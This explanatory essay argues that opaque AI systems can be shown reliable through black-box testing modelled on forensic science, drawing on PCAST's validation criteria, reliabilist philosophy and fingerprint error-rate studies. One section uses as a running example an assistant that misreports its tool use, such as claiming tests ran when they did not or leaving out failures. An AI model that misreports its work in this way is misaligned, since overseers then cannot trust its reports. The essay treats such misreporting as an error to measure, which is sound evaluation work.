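# Establishing that an opaque AI is reliable without understanding how it works

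## How forensic science tests methods it cannot look inside

An AI system is opaque when nobody can explain, step by step, why it produces its outputs. Most of today's capable systems are opaque, including large language models. People want to rely on these systems anyway, so it matters whether testing what a system does is enough to establish that it is reliable. Forensic scientists have faced much the same problem. Courts rely on fingerprint and firearms examiners whose judgement nobody can explain step by step either, and the debate over how to check those examiners has produced unusually explicit standards of evidence.

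### Why developers cannot read a model's reasons

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Programmers write the code that runs the arithmetic, but training sets the parameters. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have narrowed the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This produces a file of numbers that works, but without an explanation of how.

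Developers can look up any parameter in a network and replay every calculation behind an answer, but a single parameter usually has no particular meaning on its own. The network spreads each fact or habit over many parameters, and each of those also takes part in unrelated behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, have identified some internal patterns and traced parts of some computations, but nobody can fully explain why a frontier model produced a particular answer. The model's own explanation is another output of the same network and may not match the computation behind the answer.

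### Comparing fingerprints, bullets and DNA

In forensic comparison, an examiner tries to decide whether a sample from a crime scene and a sample from a known source, such as a suspect's finger or gun, have the same origin. The crime-scene sample might be a latent fingerprint (the often smudged and partial print a finger leaves on a surface), a bullet scratched by a gun barrel, or a stain containing the DNA of several people.

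*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), divides these methods into two kinds. In an objective method, every step is defined so precisely that a machine, or a person using little judgement, can perform it. The analysis of DNA from one person is objective, and scientists can validate it by checking each step separately. In a subjective method, such as fingerprint or firearms comparison, the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. The analysis of DNA mixtures has been moving from judgement to software, and PCAST accepted some of the programs only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA.

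A subjective method has no separate steps to check. PCAST described the procedure as a "black box" inside the examiner's head and concluded that only measurements of performance can show whether it works. To make those measurements, researchers run a black-box study, in which they give many examiners many comparison problems, compare the answers with the truth, and count the mistakes.

A neural network is hard to place in this division. A machine runs it and every operation has an exact definition, as in an objective method, but nobody knows what each step in a large network is supposed to achieve, so nobody can check it step by step. Showing that the network is reliable therefore takes the same kind of evidence as showing that a fingerprint examiner is, even though the two may reason and fail differently.

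### How wrongful convictions forced the issue

In a 1989 New York murder case, experts for the prosecution and the defence came to agree, over a 15-week hearing, that the DNA evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it. Scientists then developed better procedures, and DNA analysis became reliable enough to check older forensic methods and expose their weakness.

By 2016, DNA re-examination of old cases had exonerated 342 people, 20 of whom courts had sentenced to death. According to reviews that PCAST cites, roughly half of those convictions had rested in part on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst told the court that hair from a stocking mask matched his "in all microscopic characteristics". DNA testing later showed that none of the 13 hairs was Tribble's and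 that one came from a dog.

Some analysts were careless, but a method can produce false matches even when analysts follow it correctly. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 170 of the bureau's microscopic hair comparisons and found that 11 percent of the declared matches involved hair from different people. PCAST points out that the examiners may have followed the procedure correctly each time, since two people's hairs can look alike under a microscope. Scientists still count such a match as an error, even if nobody is at fault, and retraining the examiners would not prevent it.

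Examiners' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a latent print to a man in Oregon with "100 percent certainty", and the bureau detained him for two weeks. A second examiner had confirmed the match while knowing the first one's conclusion.

In November 2005, Congress authorised an outside review of forensic science, which a National Research Council committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners carried out. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, the resulting 2009 National Academy of Sciences report, described a system with "serious problems" that only a national overhaul could fix. It was especially critical of the comparison disciplines, many of which had no well-defined way of determining their error rates. In 2015, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on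 Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers, decided that the field still lacked a clear statement of what counts as proof that a method works, and set out to write one.

### What "reliable" means

PCAST breaks reliability into three properties, and each has to come with a measured probability. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result on analysing samples from the same sources again. It is reproducible if different examiners get the same result on the same samples. It is accurate if examiners get the right result, both for samples that share a source and for samples that don't. (Statisticians sometimes use "reliability" for consistency alone, which is a much weaker claim: an examiner who declares a match every single time is perfectly consistent.)

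Testing an AI system's repeatability means giving it the same task twice, which is worth doing because a language model's output is usually partly random. Different copies of the system correspond to different examiners.

Nobody can measure accuracy without ground truth, meaning the correct answer to each test case, known independently of whoever is taking the test. Ordinary casework rarely supplies it, so researchers have to build test cases from samples whose origin they already know. Suppose they prepare 1,000 pairs, and set aside for now the possibility that an examiner declines to decide. The counts here are invented:

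| True state of the pair | Examiner declares a match | Examiner declares no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Different sources | 12 | 588 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of same-source pairs that the examiner correctly matches, here 360 out of 400, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that the examiner wrongly matches, here 12 out of 600, or 2 percent. The same table would describe a program that watches conversations for attempts to misuse a model. Its sensitivity would be the share of real attempts that set off an alarm, and its false positive rate the share of harmless conversations that did. PCAST wants both numbers reported because either one is easy to improve by making the other worse. For use in court, the council sets a maximum false positive rate of 5 percent and adds that some applications may require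 a considerably lower rate.

Neither rate alone gives the probability that a declared match is wrong, because that also depends on how many of the compared pairs share a source. In the table, 12 of the 372 declared matches are wrong, about 3 percent. If only one pair in ten had shared a source, the same examiner with the same rates would have made 90 correct matches and 18 false ones, so one match in six would be wrong. The FBI's 11 percent for hair is also a share of declared matches, so it is not directly comparable with the false positive rate of about 1 in 40,000 suggested by earlier hair research. The two figures are still very hard to reconcile. If examiners never missed a true match, a false positive rate that low would make 11 percent of matches wrong only if they had compared nearly 5,000 different-source pairs for every same-source pair.

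### Valid in principle, valid in this case

A method has foundational validity when studies have shown that it can be reliable, at a measured error rate that suits the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner applied the method reliably in the case at hand. PCAST based both concepts on Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires expert testimony to come from "reliable principles and methods" that the expert has also "reliably applied".

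Matching DNA from a single person is a sound method, because scientists have measured the chance that two people share a full profile and found it to be tiny. But laboratories also mix up tubes and contaminate samples, and PCAST notes that such failures may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. A court that hears only the chance of a coincidental match could therefore greatly underestimate the risk that a reported match is false.

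To show validity as applied, an examiner must have taken tests that measure how often they get the right answer on material like that in the case. Passing a test on simple DNA samples is no evidence of skill with complex mixtures. The examiner must also make the procedures and notes available for review, report the method's error rates, and claim no more than the studies support. AI has the same gap between testing and use. A developer may have measured a model's error rate carefully, but a hospital may then run that model with different instructions, connected to different software, on questions the developer never tried.

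### Six criteria for a validation study

Any method can look good in a badly designed test. For studies meant to establish foundational validity, PCAST therefore set six conditions:

1. The study uses enough examiners and enough samples, and the samples represent real cases. If examiners will work with smudged partial prints, a study of clean scanned ones is irrelevant. Size matters because a short run of successes proves little: an examiner who makes no mistakes in 10 tests could still have a true error rate of 26 percent, while 100 tests without a mistake bring that upper limit down to 3 percent.
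2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with during the study have any information about the correct answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the method of analysis in advance, and do not adjust them after seeing the results.
4. People with no stake in the outcome conduct the study or oversee it. The council's model is the drug trial, which a company may pay for but independent physicians carry out.
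5. Other scientists can get the data, the software and the results, and check the conclusions.
6. Separate groups have done more than one such study and reached similar conclusions.

None of these conditions requires knowing how an examiner thinks, so the list is relevant to anyone testing a neural network. The conditions are also hard to meet. Of the seven methods PCAST (2017) assessed, it found clear support for only two, fingerprint comparison and DNA analysis of samples from one person or a simple mixture. Analysis of complex DNA mixtures had support within a limited range. The council found no supporting studies for bitemarks, shoeprints or hair. Firearms comparison did not meet the sixth condition, because only one study had an appropriate design and nobody had replicated it.

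### The Justice Department's objection

The US Department of Justice, whose prosecutors and laboratories depend on these methods, announced that it would not follow the council's recommendations. It later published its reasons in a statement that cites court rulings as recent as November 2020. The department accepts that every method has an error rate above zero, and it doesn't call any of the six conditions controversial on its own. It objects that the council made all six compulsory and treated black-box studies as the only way to establish validity.

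In part of its statement, the Department of Justice disputes the council's claim that forensic comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. The department argues that examiners measure nothing, because they judge patterns by eye and report in words. It may well be right about the definition, but the definition matters little for testing examiners. An examiner who says that two prints came from the same finger is either right or wrong, and researchers can count how often examiners are right.

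PCAST had used the rules for clinical trials as an analogy in its argument about study design. The Department of Justice checked the guidance documents that PCAST cited and found that the US Food and Drug Administration labels them non-binding and accepts several kinds of evidence for medical devices, including partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories. Under the international standard for testing laboratories, each laboratory likewise decides how much validation a method needs. The department also invoked "convergent validity", the idea that several studies with different weaknesses can together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. It listed about twenty firearms studies of various designs and put their false positive rates between zero and just over 1 percent.

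That list is weaker than it looks. The highest entry is actually 1.7 percent, and the department explains in its notes that the researchers in that study and one other reported no false positive rate, so the table gives the share of declared matches that were wrong. A more serious problem is that several of the studies used a closed set, in which the true source of every questioned bullet is always among the options. An examiner who knows that the right gun is present can identify it by elimination, and PCAST had already reported that closed-set studies understated false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a factor of 100. The Department of Justice defends the design, arguing that real evidence also arrives in groups and that guns made one after another on the same machinery produce unusually hard comparisons. Many of the forensic organisations that responded to PCAST also suggested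 that a subjective method could be validated without testing it, but none of them named a way to do so.

The department's other main argument is that error rates measured in studies don't generalize to casework. Examiners differ in skill, cases differ in difficulty, and the studies leave out the second examiner who would check the work in a real laboratory. An average over volunteers who know they are being tested may therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of one examiner's conclusion in one case. PCAST had answered an earlier version of this argument by noting that doctors report a medical test's error rates even though no patient is exactly average. That comparison justifies reporting the average, but it doesn't show how far a particular case may differ from it.

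If the department is right about study design, no checklist determines whether a method is valid, and a study that fails one of the six conditions still provides some evidence. AI developers could then combine imperfect tests of several kinds into a single case for a system's reliability. They would also have to show that the tests have different flaws, because twenty studies with the same flaw can agree closely and all be wrong.

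If an error rate from a published study really doesn't apply to other examiners or material, the Department of Justice's own witnesses are the first to suffer, because an examiner has no rate to offer until somebody tests that examiner on similar material. The department would rely instead on second opinions, quality controls and the defendant's chance to have the evidence retested. Those safeguards surely catch some errors, but finding out how many requires another test with known answers. An AI developer would be in the same position. An error rate measured on one version of a model, with one set of instructions and one group of users, would be weak evidence of the rate after any of those changed, so the developer would have to measure again close to each use.

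## What a success rate can justify, and how to state the claim

An error rate is worth measuring only if a low one gives people good reason to rely on a system they cannot explain. Philosophers have debated for decades whether it does, first about human beliefs and more recently about computers. A high success rate does seem to justify relying on a system in many cases, but only if whoever reports the rate specifies exactly which system was tested, on which inputs, and what counted as success.

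### Justified belief without an explanation

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined the relevant kind of opacity in 2009. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes his definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Humphreys compared such processes with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can justify a theorem by deciding which steps of its proof matter and checking them, but nobody can do that for a computation with billions of steps. The definition is strict, since a network stays opaque to a researcher who understands nearly all of it. It also fits fingerprint examiners, whose judgement is probably opaque even to themselves.

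Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed a theory on which nobody has to check the steps. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Wishful thinking and guesswork mostly lead to error, while eyesight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the far distance, and neither of them needs to know how eyes work. Goldman did not require perfection and left the necessary success rate vague. (His "reliable" covers only what PCAST calls accuracy.)

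Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore required only that a process that starts from other beliefs be conditionally reliable, meaning that its outputs are mostly true when its inputs are. Similarly, if a language model faithfully summarises documents that are wrong, its summary will be wrong too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a well-known counterexample to the simple version of the theory. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, yet most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. Reliabilists have several replies, but whichever is best, the users of an untested AI system would be in Norman's position even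 if the system were extremely reliable, because they would have no evidence that it was.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018. They held that a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek also required people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek named four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of robustness, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

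In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán sorts the reasons into three types of "reliability indicator". Technical indicators include measured accuracy and data quality. Scientific indicators concern whether established knowledge supports the method. Social indicators include debate, replication and acceptance by other researchers. A person can collect all of them without tracing how the algorithm turned an input into an output. Durán also thinks that a reliable algorithm is one that would usually give the right result over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, so a good record so far is not enough.

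### Faces, voices and supposed criminals

In *From understanding to justifying* (2024), Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues apply the theory to forensic AI that compares faces or voices, in work that involved the Netherlands Forensic Institute. A face-comparison network takes two images and gives a score for their similarity. The score means little by itself, so the expert collects other pairs of images where the identities are known, taken in similar lighting and at a similar angle and resolution. Suppose that the score in the case turns up 200 times as often (an invented figure) among pairs showing the same person as among pairs showing different people. The expert can then report a likelihood ratio of 200, which means that the evidence is 200 times as probable if the two images show the same person as it is if they show different people.

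Voice comparison works in much the same way, except that the expert sets aside some of the recordings to check how well the system performs under the conditions of the case. If the expert overlooks something when choosing the recordings, such as the effect of a telephone line, the ratio may come out too high or too low. The check may not reveal the error, because the same mistake affects the recordings used for checking.

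Durán and colleagues conclude that experts are justified in believing the software's output for both faces and voices. Their reasons are that developers and laboratories can validate the software, everyone knows that faces and voices carry information about identity, and a scientific consensus on the methods is emerging. Durán and colleagues expect expert witnesses to rely mainly on the technical indicators, and judges and juries to rely more on social ones such as peer review and certification.

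They contrast this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016, which sorted about 1,850 ID photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of 89.51 percent. (A figure of about 95 percent also circulates, but that is the probability that the network scores a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But the "criminal" photographs came from law enforcement and the others from a web search, so the network may have learned only to tell the sources apart. Convictions are also a poor record of who is a criminal, since courts convict innocent people.

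I think this case shows only that accuracy on the wrong photographs is not enough. Durán and colleagues conclude more broadly that accuracy is not enough, mainly because no respectable theory connects faces with crime. But PCAST's criteria would have disqualified the study without any theory of crime, because the samples did not represent real use and nobody independently knew the right answers. Background knowledge still helps, because an implausible result is a good reason to look harder for a flaw in the test.

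The social indicators seem even weaker. Courts accepted microscopic hair comparison by trained examiners, but the FBI later used DNA to show that some of the matches were false. Durán and colleagues suggest relying more on human experts when a company keeps the details of its software secret, but expert approval is worth little if the experts have nothing to examine. Durán and colleagues also admit that there is no objective way to weigh one indicator against another. It seems safer to base the argument mainly on measured performance on representative cases, and to use the other indicators as reasons to trust or doubt that measurement.

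### One answer, many success rates

Only a repeatable type of event can have a success rate, and any single event belongs to many types. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She forms the belief by sight, a fairly reliable process. Because window glass is solid, she also identifies the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually get wrong. Reliabilists have to say which type's success rate determines whether Smith's belief is justified. Goldman had already noticed this problem and pointed out that a type that contains only one event has a success rate of either 100 percent or zero.

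The same thing happens with an AI system. Suppose a medical assistant tells a parent, in Portuguese, how much of a drug to give a child. Suppose also that the assistant is right in 98 percent of all its answers, 95 percent of its medical answers, and 70 percent of its answers in Portuguese about children's doses. All three are correct success rates for the process that produced the answer.

Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type, because anyone who chooses case by case can pick whichever type gives the verdict they already favour. They think the prospects of finding one are "worse than bleak". James Beebe suggested a statistical rule, roughly that we should use the broadest type that no relevant factor divides into parts with different success rates. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this rule either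 gives no definite result or keeps splitting types until each contains only true beliefs or only false ones, which equates reliability with truth.

Without a general rule, a developer can still choose the type of case before testing, publish the choice, and then measure the success rate for that type. Choosing in advance addresses Conee and Feldman's worry about picking types to suit the verdict, at least if the type matters to users. The philosophical problem remains, because the parent still has to decide which of the three rates to apply to the answer on the screen.

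For the parent, 70 percent is the most useful number. A narrower type of case usually gives a more relevant rate, but a test of fixed size contains fewer such cases, so the measured rate is less certain. The sensible compromise is to report the overall rate and the rates for any important groups where the system does much worse. If all the groups have similar rates, the choice of type hardly matters.

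### Extending a rate to new conditions

A success rate describes the cases tested, but the people relying on it care about other cases. Goldman observed that we "simply assume" that the observed frequency will roughly continue in the long run and in other realistic situations. Justifying that assumption is a form of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones.

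Knowing how a system works can sometimes let people predict a failure that its track record would not reveal. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software included modules from the earlier Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. One of them tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and on the new rocket the number was too large. Engineers could have predicted the failure by examining that step on paper, but no number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed it.

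The example also shows that an explanation may help little even when one is available. The software was readable, but the people who reused it failed to check that it suited the new rocket. Tests can also catch some of the failures an explanation would predict. Durán and colleagues mention a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. A researcher could discover this by working out what the network responds to, or by showing it a husky in the snow.

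Durán and colleagues therefore recommend testing an algorithm on very varied data, including extremes. They say that an algorithm that does well on such data is very likely to do well in practice. That seems too optimistic to me, because testers can only vary the things they think of. Conditions can also change after the test, so Durán proposes that trust should be conditional. For example, a face-recognition system that works on uncovered faces may start to fail when a pandemic makes everyone wear masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system, but they needn't conclude that it was never reliable.

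This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A measured success rate supports claims about conditions like those in the test, and somebody has to notice when the conditions change. A good theory can also support claims about different conditions, but it is still an open question whether interpretability research could supply one for frontier models.

### When a simpler model would do

Another objection is that developers often don't need an opaque system. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that people wrongly assume a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. They focus on criminal justice, where judges have let police and prosecutors use software that the defence cannot examine.

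Their best example is the prediction of rearrest. A commercial program called COMPAS uses up to 137 inputs and a secret formula. Researchers found that a one-sentence rule predicted about as well. The rule predicts rearrest within two years only for people with more than three prior crimes, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes.

Garrett and Rudin cite a possible reason for this. Whether someone commits another crime depends heavily on chance, so many different formulas do about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple. A simple formula also makes errors easier to find. If a clerk has entered the wrong number of prior crimes, a defendant who can see the formula can point out the mistake. After a New York judge ordered the release of the code for a program that analysed DNA mixtures, concerns about its accuracy came to light, and the program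 went out of use.

The argument is strong for data that fits in a table, such as ages and counts of convictions. For raw data, such as images, sound and large bodies of text, Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique, though they describe one network that explained its identifications of birds and was as accurate as opaque ones. Nobody has a one-sentence rule that can hold a conversation or write software. So the objection is to using a language model for a job that a short checklist could do equally well, not to language models in general.

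Choosing an interpretable model wouldn't remove the need for testing either. Reading the rearrest rule shows how it reaches a prediction, but not how often its predictions are right. To find that out, researchers had to compare its predictions with records of what people later did, just as they would with an opaque program.

### The people using the system

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism but think it attributes reliability to the wrong thing. A computer's output becomes a belief only when a person reads it, and different people draw different conclusions from the same screen. They discuss KIARA, a research project developing a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's display labels an object "door, 100%", a new user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. A police officer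 who doesn't know that the robot's radiation map works for solid sources could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

Testing the software alone would therefore overestimate how often inexperienced users end up with true beliefs. If the claim is that officers can find radiation safely with the robot, the test has to include officers with the same training as real users.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate required for a process to count as reliable should rise with the stakes. In a familiar philosophical example they use, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you put off paying in a cheque. Most people would say you know the bank will be open if a delay would cost you a small fine, but would want you to check if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows, but we don't need to settle this in practice. Even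 if the stakes don't affect knowledge, an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations may be unacceptable for a radiation map.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

These arguments suggest what a claim of reliability has to contain. Suppose a developer announces that its assistant "is honest about its tool use", where tools are programs the assistant can operate, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Nobody could test this claim as stated, because no result would clearly contradict it. To make it testable, the developer has to specify the system, the range of inputs, what counts as a failure, the failure rate it will tolerate, and how long the claim lasts.

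The system includes the exact model version, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, the tools, and safeguards such as filters and monitoring programs. Adding the instruction "always confirm that you have completed the task" might make the assistant produce more false confirmations, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

The developer might define the range of inputs as ordinary conversations in English and Spanish in which the assistant can use its tools. It should say whether this range includes tasks that run for hours and involve hundreds of tool calls, and users who try to provoke false reports. Leaving out an unusual but real situation can do serious harm. Durán describes how NarxCare, a program that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

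Defining failure takes the most thought. Tool use is a convenient subject because ordinary software can log every tool call and its result, which provides ground truth independent of the assistant's account. A failure could be any statement about tool use that contradicts the log, such as a claim that the assistant ran a test when it didn't, that a search returned something it didn't return, or that a command succeeded when it produced an error. As in Goldman's conditional reliability, if a search engine returns a false article and the assistant reports the contents accurately, the assistant has made no error about its tool use.

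The developer has to decide in advance whether omissions count against the assistant, for example if it mentions nine tests that passed and leaves out the one that failed. "Honest" also suggests something about intention, which the developer can't determine from the log. "Accurate" would be a better word, because the developer can measure how often the assistant's reports are accurate.

The tolerated rate should depend on how many failures people could live with. Suppose the developer tolerates a failure in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the assistant has 10 million conversations a day:

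10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 failures a day

That is about 36,500 failures a year from a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the developer instead started by deciding that only 5 failures a day were acceptable, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 2 million.

The number of failures a rate allows also depends on the unit. If only 3 million of the daily conversations involve tools, a rate of 1 in 100,000 tool-using conversations allows 30 failures a day instead of 100. Failures also differ in severity. Falsely claiming to have searched the web is usually a nuisance, but falsely claiming to have backed up a hospital's records could be a disaster. A single rate for both would hide this difference, so the more serious failures should have their own limit.

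Finally, the claim needs an expiry date, because users and their tasks change even when the system doesn't. A complete version might read:

> This claim covers this version of the assistant, with its released instructions, tools and safeguards, in ordinary English or Spanish conversations where tools are available. In at most 1 in 100,000 of these conversations, the assistant makes a statement about tool use that contradicts the log, or leaves out a logged error that affects the result. The claim expires after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changes any part of the system.

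This claim is much less attractive than "honest about its tool use", but someone could show that it is false. To support it, the developer would need a very large test, with an upper confidence bound on the failure rate no higher than 1 in 100,000.

### Averages, abilities and catastrophes

The claim about tool use concerns an average rate. People also make two other kinds of safety claim, that a system lacks a dangerous ability and that it will never commit a catastrophic act. These need different evidence, because a good average doesn't establish either.

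To support a claim about an average failure rate, testers take a representative sample of cases and count the failures. A few failures don't refute the claim as long as the failure rate stays within the claimed limit.

A claim that a system lacks an ability concerns the most the system can do. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network. Millions of ordinary conversations would provide almost no evidence for this, because hardly anyone asks the model to try. Testers have to try seriously to get the model to succeed, with good instructions, suitable tools and plenty of time. A single genuine success refutes the claim. If every attempt fails, a more skilful tester may still be able to get the model to succeed, so the developer should state how hard the testers tried, for example that ten specialists worked for a month with a given set of tools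 and failed to get the model to break in.

The hardest claim to support is that a system will never do something catastrophic. Durán reports a related objection to reliabilism, raised by Humphreys. A rare error can be so serious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable, even though it barely changes the success rate. Durán's main illustration is Ariane 5.

Durán replies that a serious error may result from a random fault that is unlikely to recur. If independent runs under similar conditions produce the same error, the fault is probably systematic, and people should reconsider their trust. This is sensible for errors that can safely be repeated. But one of Durán's reviewers objected that nobody could reasonably rerun the Ariane 5 launch, and Durán agreed that such a case needs different treatment. Also, learning that a random fault caused a disaster would offer little reassurance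 if the system runs often enough for random faults to recur.

An assistant that has 10 million conversations a day will have 365 billion in a century. If society were willing to accept one catastrophic act in that time, the rate could be no higher than 1 in 365 billion conversations. No developer can measure a rate that low by running test conversations. Failures in different conversations are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. An unusual input that triggers a harmful act in one copy may trigger it in thousands of others on the same day.

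A claim of this kind therefore has to rest on something besides an average. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, or that a safeguard would stop the act before it did harm, and each argument would need its own test. Sometimes the claim doesn't have to depend on the model's behaviour at all. For example, an assistant with no access to a hospital's records cannot delete them, even if it often misreports what its tools have done.

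## Measuring an error rate on cases with known answers

A claim about an average failure rate is the easiest kind of safety claim to test, but people often conclude too much from a count of failures. The test may be far too small to support the rate they claim, or it may consist of a few questions asked repeatedly.

Some of the most careful tests of this kind involve fingerprint examiners. After the mistaken match in the Madrid bombing case, a committee at the FBI Laboratory recommended research on how well examiners perform. In the first large study, scientists from the FBI and Noblis, a research organisation, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*).

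### Choosing the cases

Ideally, testers would draw cases at random from a complete list of those the system will face. The failure rate in the sample would then be a fair estimate of the rate in use. No such list exists for fingerprints. Nobody can list all the latent print examiners in the United States either, so the team opened the study to any practising examiner. Most participants were volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience.

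Experts picked the prints to cover the range of quality found in casework, and the team deliberately made the comparisons hard. For pairs from different sources, the team searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked like the latent print, which is also how police often find a suspect. A large majority of the examiners who answered a survey agreed that the prints were representative of casework. This is decent evidence that the test was realistic, though weaker than a random sample would provide.

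The choice of cases can change the measured error rate a lot. Four of the five latent prints that examiners falsely matched came from galvanised metal, although only 18 percent of the latent prints in different-source pairs did. A laboratory that handles a lot of metal might therefore make more false matches than the examiners in the study, and other laboratories might make fewer.

AI developers are in a better position because they can often sample at random from real conversations with their products. If their staff write the test prompts instead, the test measures the failure rate in situations the staff thought of, which may be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

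### Knowing the right answers

The latent prints in the study came from 21 people, who left them under controlled conditions, so the team knew which finger had made each one.

A log of tool calls gives equally firm ground truth for an assistant's reports about its tools, but other AI tests depend on an answer key that somebody wrote, which may be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For one test, they used only 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in a standard set, because other researchers had found errors such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in the other 24. The agents' measured accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set.

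Errors in the answer key limit how low a failure rate testers can measure. If the key is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, a perfect system will appear to fail about that often. Testers can recheck every apparent failure by hand, but this won't reveal cases where the system and the key give the same wrong answer.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the testers should write down how many cases they will run, what counts as a failure, how they will treat inconclusive answers and participants who drop out, and how they will calculate the confidence bound. If they make these choices afterward, they can make the result look better without reporting anything false.

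A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police shows how much an error rate can depend on whether clerical errors are counted. Fingerprint examiners made 42 false matches in the 995 comparisons of different-source prints where they reached a conclusion, a rate of 4.2 percent. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, but they couldn't be certain. Excluding those 35 would have lowered the rate to 0.7 percent. PCAST considered it inappropriate to remove errors after the fact, and reported the higher rate with its upper confidence bound of 5.4 percent. There seems to be no good reason to exclude clerical errors, since in a real case they can also send the wrong person to prison.

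AI developers can repair a system partway through testing, so they face an extra temptation to keep counting successes from before the repair. Suppose a model passes 200,000 test conversations, then fails one, and its developer retrains it to remove the fault. The 200,000 successes came from the old model, so the developer has to start the count again, preferably with new cases, because the retrained model may have learned the answers to the old ones.

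### What the examiners got wrong

Ulery's team gave fingerprint examiners several weeks to complete the test, on software that showed the pairs in a fixed order and did not let them go back. The examiners knew it was a test. They made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. They made far more errors when the prints came from the same finger, wrongly deciding in 7.5 percent of those comparisons that the prints came from different fingers. Eighty-five percent of examiners made at least one such false exclusion, although 65 percent had said they were unaware of having made any since their training.

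About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs they had already seen, without telling them so. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) reports that examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their matches and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Examiners repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions but none of the four false matches retested. The false matches look more like one-off mistakes, while some of the false exclusions probably came from something misleading in the prints.

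A follow-up study used a newer FBI database that can turn up closer lookalikes, which might have made false matches more common. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, analysed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. Each examiner was due to see 80 pairs from different sources and 20 from the same source. They made erroneous identifications in 0.2 percent of their responses to different-source pairs, and the team found no evidence that the new database had made things worse. False exclusions made up 4.2 percent of responses to same-source pairs. (This looks like an improvement on 7.5 percent, but the 4.2 percent is a share of all responses, including those where the examiner found the latent print unusable. Counted that way, the 2011 figure would be 5.3 percent.)

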